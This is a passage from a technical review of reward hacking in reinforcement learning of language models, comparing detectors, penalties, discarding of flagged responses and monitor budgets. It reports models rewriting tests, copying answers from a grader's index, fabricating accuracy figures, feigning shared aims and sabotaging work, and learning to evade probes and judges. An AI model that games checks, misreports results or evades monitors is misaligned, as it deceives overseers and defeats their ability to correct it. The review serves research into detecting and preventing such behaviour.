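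*hacktrace* (2026) used both kinds of check to compare two penalties on suspected cheating, one based on its own detector and one on the model's self-report. A judge labeled each passing attempt as honest or cheating, and hidden tests then rechecked those labeled honest. With strong penalties, 16 to 18% of attempts on new problems passed both checks, compared with 3 to 6% under plain GRPO. Without the hidden tests, part of this gain could have been cheating that the judge missed.

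Responses that a detector does not flag also need auditing. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) used fixed rules to search the logs of agent runs for exploits, then reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But finding none in 50 is compatible with almost 6% of all unflagged runs containing one. If the rules flag 6.5% of runs, the average in the benchmark's ordinary environment, the true exploit rate could be nearly 12%.

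If no honest response can pass a task, every pass is a hack, so no judge is needed to detect it. Thaman describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, built on this principle. Adding a few such tasks to an evaluation, but not to training, is an easy way to check for hacking. The hacking rate on ordinary tasks may be much lower, because honest responses can pass them.

### Attempts, successes and correct answers

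A hack rate should count only responses that pass without doing the task. Failed attempts need a separate count, because a variation on a failed attempt may later succeed. In Wu and Tang's runs, counting only successful hacks would have missed the early, mostly failed attempts to rewrite the tests, a behavior that later became dominant. Gui's sealed environments are the extreme case, since nearly all the models tried to hack them but none could succeed.

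Papers also differ in how they count correct responses that use the exploit. Deng and colleagues give each response exactly one label, so a program that solves the problem but triggers their rule for hacks counts only as a hack. Counting all such responses only as hacks would raise the hack rate of the LeetCode model in *Steering RL Training* from 79% to 93% and understate its ability to solve problems by 14 percentage points. Either method is defensible, but results are comparable only between papers that use the same one.

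Thaman avoids the problem by scoring correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can count as both correct and an exploit. OpenAI's o3, for example, completed 87.9% of the benchmark's tasks and had an exploit rate of 11.8%, both the second-highest of 13 models. In one run, it had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It listed the files, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps instead of the eight or so needed to do the task as intended. The answers were right, so a test of correctness alone would have recorded an ordinary success.

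### Closing and changing the loophole

Accuracy measured with the loophole open counts both real solutions and hacks. In Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi-4-mini hacked in nearly every response when it could change the tests and solved almost nothing when it could not. To measure how much better the run could have gone without hacking, one also needs a model trained without the loophole, which solved far more in that experiment. Wong and colleagues make the same comparison on their test set and also include the untrained model. Comparing against that baseline shows whether the run made the model worse.

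Benchmarks used as an independent check can also have loopholes. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents copied reference solutions both during training and on two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. On a task from the Django web framework, the model used a Git command to retrieve the official fix, applied it and checked the result. On FeatureBench, it found the missing code in a parallel source directory and then repaired the import errors. Higher scores on these benchmarks would have looked like independent confirmation that training had worked. The developers removed the leaked copies and the Git history that exposed solutions, and restored protected test files so that an agent's edits could not affect its score.

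Testing only the exact loophole from training can make a model's hacking look broader or narrower than it is. Changing the loophole's details helps to distinguish a model that learned one trick from a model that learned a general tendency. The model in *Steering RL Training* also replaced renamed test functions, so a filter for the original name would have missed most of the hacking. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, hacking carried over to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models, so a reassuring result with one model family may not hold for another.

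Evaluators also need to vary the wording of the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models with prompts that described the loophole, and both exploited it in nearly 100% of responses. When the researchers removed the description at test time, hacking almost disappeared. Testing with only one of the two prompts would therefore have given a hack rate near 100% or near zero for the same model. They conclude that the behaviour depends on the prompt and is not deeply internalised. This fits the two prompts they compared, but other prompts might also bring the hack back.

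### Seeds and unfinished answers

Hacking can take over in one run and not in another with identical settings. On Wong and colleagues' easiest dataset, it took over in six of ten runs. At that rate, if a developer tests a countermeasure that does nothing by making one run with it and one without, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that hacking takes over only in the run without it. Even with ten runs of each kind, a drop from six takeovers to two could be due to chance (p = 0.17 in Fisher's exact test).

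Using the same seeds for both methods removes some but not all of this noise. In the longest runs of *hacktrace*, honest passes averaged 21.5% with its own detector and 16.8% with the self-report penalty. Across seven pairs of runs, the 95% interval for the difference was −1.9 to +11.4 points. A single pair could easily have shown a large advantage for either method.

Responses that hit the length or time limit should be counted separately. Deng and colleagues count time-outs together with wrong answers, while Moya and colleagues record format errors and truncated responses separately. Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, 100 are hacks, 200 are correct, 300 are wrong and 400 are honest attempts cut off at the limit. Hacks make up a third of the passes. If the developer raises the limit and 200 of the truncated attempts are then correct, the hacked share falls to 20%, even though the policy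 hasn't changed. The hacked share can also rise during training if honest attempts grow longer and start to hit the limit.

In Ye and colleagues' forecasting experiment, many unusable answers would likewise have passed for bad forecasts if nobody had counted them.

### Does a learned hack spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might also do other harmful things. This concern comes partly from fine-tuning research. In 2025, Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

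MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they gave models additional training on synthetic documents, then trained them in real production coding environments. Models that learned to hack became misaligned on all of the researchers' evaluations. These models pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and changing the training prompts (a method called inoculation prompting) all helped.

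Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the original study with open models on programming-contest problems. According to the same summary, they got reward hacking consistently but misalignment inconsistently. The summary's own experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, also produced hacking without egregious misalignment. The synthetic documents may therefore have contributed to the strong effect in the original study, though the experiments also differ in models and environments.

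A study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) found a narrower kind of spread. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. They then placed it in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and it attacked too. On tests that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

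MacDiarmid and colleagues found misbehaviour across many situations, while Qi and colleagues found it wherever the situation looked like a graded task. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may regard cheating a grader as part of passing its training, and so has no reason to see itself as bad. This would fit the work on insecure code, in which a model did not become harmful in general when the prompts asked for such code for a security class. It would also fit the success of inoculation prompting, which changes how the prompt presents the behaviour.

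The blog also reports a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from planned behaviour, such as attacking a server. Nostalgebraist proposes that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, but that planned cheating does not, because it is useful only when there is a score to raise. The evidence is Nostalgebraist's daily use of two recent models, so the theory is still a hypothesis.

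Astral Codex Ten calls Qi and colleagues' result potentially great news, because the damage from flawed training tasks would be limited to similar tasks. The result is less reassuring if ordinary work often resembles a graded task. For example, a coding agent whose program has to pass a company's automated tests may well treat those tests as a grader.

OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting. A test for such models should present the same request with and without a visible grader, because Hacker Opus would have passed a test that used only ordinary conversation.

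Audits have also missed this kind of behaviour outside experiments. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. A model can complete it only by breaking the rules, as with impossible programming tasks.

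### Rates in released models

The most recent comparison is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan published in late 2026 as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Reward hacking rate |
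|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had rates above 10%. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be explained by scoring details. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations agents meet, and a different selection could change the order of models with similar rates.

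Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets the target cheating rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Over 100 independent opportunities, a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and a model with a rate of 4.1% would have a 98% chance.

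Thaman's benchmark tests 13 older models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. The tasks can be solved honestly, but they also contain shortcuts like those in common evaluation setups. Each task has a standard version and a hard version, which has the same shortcuts but takes more work to solve honestly.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
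|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. The gap between their hacking rates is good evidence that something in the later training increased hacking. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, let alone a particular estimator, because the rest of that training differed too. Small differences in the table mean little, because Thaman ran only ten instances per family of tasks, each with six steps. Some of the reported rates for a single family are as low as 0.3%, which is too small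 for a sample of that size to measure.

Exploitation also rose sharply when agents had to complete five linked steps instead of four. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. In one run of the data task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and found that it never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

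All 13 models exploited the hard versions of the tasks more often than the standard ones. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. For the two Claude models with no exploits on standard tasks, the increase is too small to be statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all the models is significant. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on hard ones.

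## Penalising, discounting or discarding flagged responses

When a monitor flags a passing response as a hack, the trainer can lower its reward or leave it out of the update. A response with a lowered reward can still be made more probable, because its advantage depends on how the new reward compares with the other rewards in the group.

### One group under five treatments

Suppose a group of eight responses contains two hacks, one correct solution and five failures. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and the monitor flags exactly the two hacks. The table gives the centred advantages.

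| Treatment of the two hacks | Group mean | Each hack | Correct solution | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Reward halved to 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Failure reward, 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Reward of −1 | −0.125 | −0.875 | +1.125 | +0.125 |
| Discarded | 0.167 | no update | +0.833 | −0.167 |

Halving the reward is too mild here because each hack's reward is still above the group mean. A discounted hack gets a positive advantage whenever its reward exceeds the average reward of the unflagged responses, which is 1/6 in this group. On a prompt that the model rarely solves, that average is close to zero, so almost any discount leaves the hack with a positive advantage.

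Discarding looks neutral, but it has the same effect as setting each hack's reward to 1/6, the average of the other responses. A discarded hack therefore does better than an honest failure. Over many groups, and apart from a constant factor, the expected update is

$$\nabla c + w\,\nabla h$$

where $c$ is the probability of a correct response and $h$ the probability of a hack. The weight $w$ is the reward that the treatment gives a hack: 1 if untreated, 0.5 if halved, then 0 or −1. For discarding, $w$ is the share of correct responses among the unflagged ones. If that share is 20%, discarding values a hack at a fifth of a correct solution.

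The reward of −1 discourages hacks most strongly, but it also lowers the group mean below zero. As a result, every failed response, including a failed attempt at the same hack, gets a small positive advantage.

### When only hacks pass

When the model cannot solve a prompt, every response that passes is a hack. In a group of two hacks and six failures, each hack gets an advantage of +0.75 if untreated and +0.375 if its reward is halved. Giving the hacks the same reward as the failures makes all eight rewards equal, so the group causes no update. Discarding the hacks also causes no update, because the six remaining rewards are equal. Of the five treatments, only a reward of −1 makes the hacks less likely, by giving each an advantage of −0.75.

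Standardising cancels the discount completely in such a group, just as it cancels the weight of an auxiliary reward. The hacks get an advantage of +1.62 whether their reward is 1, 0.5 or 0.01, and any reward below zero gives them −1.62.

HackFree-GRPO (Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for coding agents, scores every agent run with a detector that stays frozen during training. It discounts the rewards of some suspicious runs and filters out others. It uses centred advantages, so the discounts don't cancel, but the paper shows that a discounted hack can keep a positive advantage.

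Li and colleagues also compared the failure reward with a negative reward in the LeetCode environment, where the model can replace the tests. They started from a model that already hacked in 24% of its responses and trained it for 40 steps, with a strong verifier checking every response that passed. With the failure reward, three runs ended with hacks in 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of responses. With a negative reward, equivalent to −1 in the example, strict hacking disappeared in all three runs, and at most 0.12% of responses still attempted the hack. The failure reward can evidently work, but it is unreliable once a hack is common.

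### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, lowers a response's reward according to the model's internal activity. It first finds a direction in the model's hidden states that represents taking shortcuts. For this, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In one pair, a worker either closes support tickets unresolved to raise a score or fixes the underlying problems. The direction is the average difference between the hidden states of the two versions over 60 of the pairs. It ranked the two versions correctly in all 20 remaining pairs.

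During training, the method handles each group as follows:

1. It projects each response's hidden state onto the direction, which gives a shortcut score $s_i$.
2. It standardises the scores within the group to get $z_i$, with a lower limit on the standard deviation so that tiny differences don't count for much.
3. It lowers the reward of every response with a score above the group's average.
4. It computes GRPO's standardised advantages from the new rewards.

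According to the paper, the hidden state comes from the last token of the prompt. But all responses in a group share the prompt, so they would all get the same score. The method presumably uses a hidden state from the response instead.

Wu and Tang tested two ways of lowering the reward. The additive version subtracts a penalty, and the multiplicative version scales the reward:

$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha\max(z_i,0), \qquad r_i' = r_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]\big)$$

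The sigmoid rises from 0.5 at $z_i = 0$ towards 1, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]$ restricts the reduction to above-average scores.

The penalty must be applied before normalisation so that the group's mean and standard deviation reflect it. In the earlier group of two hacks and six failures, if the trainer standardises the original rewards and then sets the hacks' advantages to zero, each failure still gets an advantage of −0.54. The update therefore still discourages honest attempts as though the hacks had deserved their reward. Setting the hacks' rewards to zero before normalisation removes this push too. Wu and Tang add that this order prevents normalisation from undoing the discount, but in a group where only hacks pass, normalisation undoes any discount that leaves the hack's reward above the failures' rewards.

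The method's effect therefore depends heavily on the coefficient $\alpha$. In Wu and Tang's environment, a hack earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure that compiles earns 0.5. In the multiplicative version with $\alpha = 1$, a hack one standard deviation above the average score still earns 0.94, more than a failure. With $\alpha = 2$ it earns −1.6, and any above-average score takes the reward to zero or below, so the method does more than discount the hack. When they raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2, Phi-4-mini's hack rate dropped from 84.0% to 24.9%.

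The additive version with $\alpha = 2$ lowers a hack's reward to the failure reward only if the hack's score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the scores separate hacks cleanly from other responses, hacks can score that high only when they make up at most four of 16 responses. The penalty therefore weakens as the hack spreads, which may explain why this version did worse in the results below.

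| Treatment during training | Phi-4-mini, hack rate | Phi-4-mini, accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while sampling | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

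These are the two models whose hacking first failed, then declined and later returned. Wu and Tang measured their hack rate with the loophole open and their accuracy on LeetCode problems with it closed. Without a loophole during training, the two models reached 15.2% and 6.8% accuracy, so the multiplicative version recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also cut Qwen3-4B's hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised its accuracy from 11.5% to 20.1%. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, with only a general question about whether a response exploited the evaluator, gave a hack rate close to that of the multiplicative version. The paper gives one figure per method and doesn't report the spread between runs, so the ranking of these two methods is uncertain.

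Removing the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model generates responses worked less well. Wu and Tang explain that this leaves the reward unchanged, so training can still teach the model the shortcut through other directions.

Because the scores are relative to the group, the method cannot distinguish a group full of hacks from a group without any. If every response in a group is a hack, those with above-average scores lose their reward and the others keep it, so GRPO reinforces the hacks that look least like shortcuts. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores to avoid rewarding the model for suppressing its score, but subtracting the group mean restores that incentive.

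In a group without hacks, the same rule takes the reward away from any correct solution whose score is slightly above average. This did little harm in an environment with no loophole, where Phi-4-mini reached 15.0% with the multiplicative version, almost the same as without it. If the scores of honest solutions have little to do with correctness, these mistakes are nearly random, and random errors mostly slow learning.

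### Why hacking returned under discarding

*Steering RL Training* compared penalising flagged responses with discarding them in the LeetCode environment, using three runs of Qwen3-4B for each combination of treatment and monitor. It set the penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests, which lowers a flagged hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the failure reward in the example above.

When an exact monitor checked every response against the real tests, the final hack rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with discarding, compared with 79% without treatment. Both treatments also produced models that solved more test problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it.

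Even 0.9% is surprising, since no hack had contributed to an update. In longer runs, Wong and colleagues found that hacking took over in four of ten seeds under exact discarding. They attribute this to the monitor flagging only responses that both replaced the tests and had a wrong solution. Correct solutions that replaced the tests stayed in the batch and earned the full reward, so the model learned to replace the tests. After that, every wrong solution with replaced tests was a hack.

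If the one correct solution in the group of eight also replaces the tests, the advantages of all responses that replace the tests add up to +0.83 under discarding. The failure reward lowers this sum to +0.625, since the two hacks now count slightly against replacing the tests, and a reward of −1 lowers it to −0.625. The failure reward thus offers some protection that discarding lacks, but it also fails if enough correct solutions replace the tests.

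Flagging every attempt would close this gap. The monitor in *hacktrace* is trained to recognise shortcuts such as deleting a failing test, whether or not they succeed. Wong and colleagues instead combined discarding with a more sensitive monitor, which catches many unsuccessful attempts as well as successful hacks. In both cases, however, some correct solutions lose their reward.

Discarding is safer when the model trains by imitation. In rejection fine-tuning, the model generates responses, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model learns to reproduce them. Failures contribute nothing to the update, so a discarded hack is treated the same as a failure, and the expected update is $\nabla c$. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used this approach with a detector called GRIFT. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient that the reasoning would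 produce, compresses it into a short fingerprint, and uses the fingerprint to judge whether the response is a hack. On maths, code and logic problems, GRIFT detected hacks over 25% better in relative terms than strong earlier methods. Filtering with it reduced hacking and improved performance on the actual tasks.

### How large a penalty does an imperfect monitor need?

A real monitor misses some hacks and flags some honest work. Let $t$ be the share of hacks it flags, $f$ the share of honest attempts it flags, and $c$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. If a flagged response loses $P$ times the reward for a pass, a hack earns $1 - Pt$ on average and an honest attempt $c - Pf$. Honest attempts earn more if

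$$P > \frac{1-c}{t-f}$$

The denominator is again Youden's index, now for the monitor. The next table applies the formula to an exact monitor, monitors with random errors, and two real monitors from the later study by Wong and colleagues. One is a judge model, Qwen3 235B, which flagged 67% of hacks and 3.5% of honest responses in tests before training. The other is a probe, a small classifier that takes the trained model's internal activations as input. It was trained on general examples of deception and flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of honest responses.

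| Monitor | $t-f$ | Penalty needed if 20% of honest attempts succeed | Penalty needed if 35% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 90% accurate, random errors | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Judge model | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Deception probe | 0.41 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The calculation is approximate, since GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards. On a prompt the model never solves, $c$ is zero and the required penalty is higher. Still, the calculation shows why a penalty equal to the pass reward, the standard choice in both studies, is barely enough for a 90% monitor and too small for a 70% one.

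*Steering RL Training* simulated these two monitors by randomly flipping exact labels. With the 90% monitor and the penalty, hacking took over in one of three runs, and the average final hack rate was 15%. In the run that failed, about a fifth of responses were hacks by step 100. Nine tenths of these hacks earned 0.5 and the rest earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8, while most incorrect responses earned 0.5. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have lowered the hacks' average reward to −0.10. A larger penalty also takes more reward from correct solutions that the monitor flags.

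Discarding offers no such adjustment. Training ignores the flagged hacks, so they cannot offset the reinforcement that missed hacks usually receive. With the simulated monitors, discarding reduced hacking less than the penalty did but also harmed coding accuracy less.

Results were similar with the study's own probe and judge. The probe, which had learned from hacks in the same kind of environment, was only 80% accurate during training, but using it for a penalty kept the hack rate at 0% in all three runs. With discarding, one of three runs ended in a takeover. One possibility the researchers mention is that the probe also responds to early signs of hacking, which could make it more effective than its accuracy suggests. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was only about 50% accurate during training but flagged 85 to 95% of hacks. Its penalty still protected against hacking, while two of three runs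 with discarding ended in a takeover. Coding accuracy fell under both treatments.

Across all five monitors, hacking ended above 20% in one of 15 runs with a penalty and in four of 15 with discarding. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.33, Fisher's exact test). Under both treatments, the model ended up better at coding when the monitor was more accurate. At equal monitor accuracy, coding accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with discarding than with a penalty (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

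Discarding can also fail by removing too many responses. In one run with the probe, the trainer discarded more than half of the responses, and the few hacks that the probe missed made up most of the rest. In a run with the judge, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made more mistakes. The judge soon flagged nearly every response, and almost all of those it didn't flag were hacks.

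### Monitors that the model learns to evade

Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to conceal its hacking. Wong and colleagues cite later studies of when this happens. In one, Drori and colleagues found that training against a monitor that sees only the final output can also lead a model to obscure its reasoning. In others, models changed their internal representations to evade a probe when the probe supplied most of the reward, or when training optimised directly against it.

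A simple penalty was enough in Wong and colleagues' own experiments, whereas hacking took over in most runs with either the deception probe or the Qwen3 235B judge. The probe that succeeded earlier had seen hacks from the environment, and its runs were half as long, so the results do not necessarily conflict. The deception probe's penalty was also too small from the start, by the calculation above, so part of the failure can be explained without evasion. Wong and colleagues likewise found that, with the lightest penalties, the model learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor.

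Evasion did occur with stronger monitoring. The model first found hacks that the probe had always missed. Later, after hacking had become common, the probe's scores also fell because the model's internal representations had changed. Wong and colleagues measure this drift by feeding the same response to the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. They interpret the drift as evasion, but the model may instead have stopped representing hacks as deceptive after thousands of rewarded examples. The drift alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

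Hacks more often came with reassuring text in runs monitored by the judge. Explanations followed the code in 29% of these hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and printed test cases with labels appeared in 21%, compared with 5%. The judge was slightly less accurate on such responses, but the correlations are too weak (about −0.03) for either feature to explain much of its failure. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points in the first three runs. Three other judges that were not used in training also did 30 to 34 points worse on the later responses, so switching judges after the run would not have revealed most of the hacks.

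A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy during training. Several judges scored similarly on the test set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. The simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors of similar accuracy, because their errors were random and a model cannot exploit random errors.

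Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. When the monitor accounted for more of the total reward, they saw less hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but the representations drifted more in runs with a probe. When the penalty grew with the score and could reach twice the pass reward, 40% of runs degenerated into useless output, such as a program that prints "Hello, world!".

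GRPO's normalisation helps explain the collapse. If the monitor penalises 15 of 16 responses to a hard prompt, the one it doesn't flag has the highest reward in the group, even if that response is useless. If the 15 penalised responses have equal rewards, the unflagged one gets a standardised advantage of 3.75, the same as a lone correct solution would get.

Discarding flagged responses caused no drift with the probe, presumably because they then give the model no direct signal about what the probe flags. The model could still hack in ways that the probe had missed from the beginning. Discarding brought no benefit with the judge.

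A low hack rate does not guarantee that the monitor still works. In one run with a very sensitive probe, no hacking broke out. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of responses at first, but the model's representations slowly shifted until the probe flagged almost none. The share of hacks it caught in a fixed set from other runs fell from 89% to 48%. If the model had found the hack later, the probe would have missed about half of such hacks. Running the monitor on the same labelled hacks at every checkpoint would reveal this decline.

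Wong and colleagues then tried their recommendations in two other environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more hacks and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge or, when the monitor was a probe, discarded flagged responses. The first environment gives medical advice a reward of 1 if it agrees with a physician and 0.5 if it wrongly agrees with the patient's own theory. Here the changes cut hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge.

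The probe in that experiment was crude, flagging 75% of hacks and 48% of honest answers. Discarding flagged responses may have worked anyway because a hack earned a reward of only 0.5. On the easier prompts, the untrained model gave a correct answer more than half the time, so a hack the probe missed would often still fall below its group's mean reward.

The second environment rewards short biographies for accuracy and quality but gives double weight to the number of facts, so the model learns to invent facts. The improved judge cut hacking by 86 points. The improved probe cut it by only 9 and caught 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. The easier prompts and discarding made the probe's result slightly worse. The ICML abstract gives the overall reduction that Wong and colleagues first reported, from 70–100% to 0%. In their November 2026 version, they report only that some interventions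 brought hacking back to its level before training.

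## Spending a limited budget of strong checks

A monitor is usually practical to run on a whole batch, but the model can exploit its mistakes. A strong verifier, such as a full test suite or a careful human reviewer, makes fewer mistakes but may be impractical to run on every pass. Since the trainer cannot tell from the training verifier's rewards which passes are hacks, even a few strong checks add information. Li and colleagues study how to use a fixed budget of these checks in GRPO. The trainer has to decide which passes to check and what reward to give a hack once it is caught.

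In experiments where the budget for strong checks covered only some of the passes, either of two obvious choices was enough to let hacking spread. One was checking passes at random, and the other was giving a caught hack the same reward as an ordinary failure.

### The reward for a caught hack

Let $a$ be the reward for a pass and $b$ the reward for a failure. Li and colleagues give a caught hack the reflected penalty

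$$c = 2b - a$$

which lies as far below the failure reward as the pass reward lies above it. In the LeetCode environment, where the model can replace the tests, $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so the penalty is −2.5.

Suppose a group of 16 contains four hacks and 12 failures. Without a check, the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.34, so each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure has an advantage of −0.56. If the strong verifier catches all four hacks and they receive the failure reward, all 16 rewards are 0.5 and every advantage is zero. With the reflected penalty, the mean is −0.25 and the hacks lie 2.25 below it instead of 2.25 above. The standard deviation is still 1.34, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign.

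The next table adds a mixed group, with one hack, three correct solutions and 12 failures.

| Reward for a caught hack | Four hacks, 12 failures | One hack, three correct, 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no check) | hack +1.68, failure −0.56 | hack +1.68, correct +1.68, failure −0.56 |
| 0.5 (failure reward) | all zero | hack −0.47, correct +2.02, failure −0.47 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | hack −1.68, failure +0.56 | hack −2.25, correct +1.75, failure −0.25 |

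The failure reward works reasonably well in the mixed group because the correct solutions raise the mean reward above it. On prompts that the model can pass only by hacking, the failure reward only stops the hacks from being reinforced.

When a group contains only hacks and ordinary failures, standardising the advantages cancels the size of the penalty. In one LeetCode run, a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking. With centred advantages, that penalty would push against hacking only a quarter as strongly as a penalty of −1. No penalty helps when all 16 responses are hacks and the strong verifier catches them all, because their rewards are equal again and every advantage is zero.

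### Why groups with few passes come first

Suppose the trainer checks each group with probability $p$ and uses the reflected penalty. In a group whose passes are all hacks, the push towards hacking stays at full strength with probability $1-p$ and reverses with probability $p$, so on average it is $1-2p$ times its original strength. Checking a third of the groups at random leaves a third of the push, and the trainer would have to check more than half of them to make hacking less likely.

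A smaller budget can still reverse the overall push if the trainer chooses well which groups to check. A group with $k$ passes takes $k$ checks, and by the formula for standardised advantages, each hack in it has less weight as $k$ grows. The next table shows five groups of 16 in which every pass is a hack.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each hack | Sum over the hacks | Reduction per check |
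|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The batch has 30 passes, and their advantages add up to +30.3. Checking each group with probability 1/3 uses the budget of ten checks on average and lowers the expected sum to +10.1. If the trainer starts with the groups that have the fewest passes, it can check the first three completely with eight checks. The two remaining checks are too few for the group with ten passes, so the trainer checks that whole group with probability 2/10. This also uses ten checks on average, but it lowers the expected sum to −4.8.

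Li and colleagues call this method low-pass budgeted audits. They set the budget as a fraction of the passes in the batch, so the number of checks falls when hacks disappear and fewer responses pass.

They prove that this order is optimal if the expected reduction per check in the sum of the hacks' advantages never rises with the number of passes. The proof covers methods that check whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. It treats the budget like a knapsack, in which one packs the items with the highest value per unit of weight first.

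The condition can fail when lone passes are mostly correct. In the table, a check on a lone pass is worth 7.5 if the pass is certain to be a hack, but 0.75 if the chance is one in ten. A check in the group of 12 would be worth more than that, at 1.1, if all the passes there were hacks. Low-pass-first checking therefore suits environments where hacks are common on the hardest prompts, and it is worth confirming this on a labelled sample first. The order was optimal in 123 of 144 test cases and very close to optimal in the rest. These cases came from 72 samples of about 1,000 prompts from the two test environments, each scored by two objectives.

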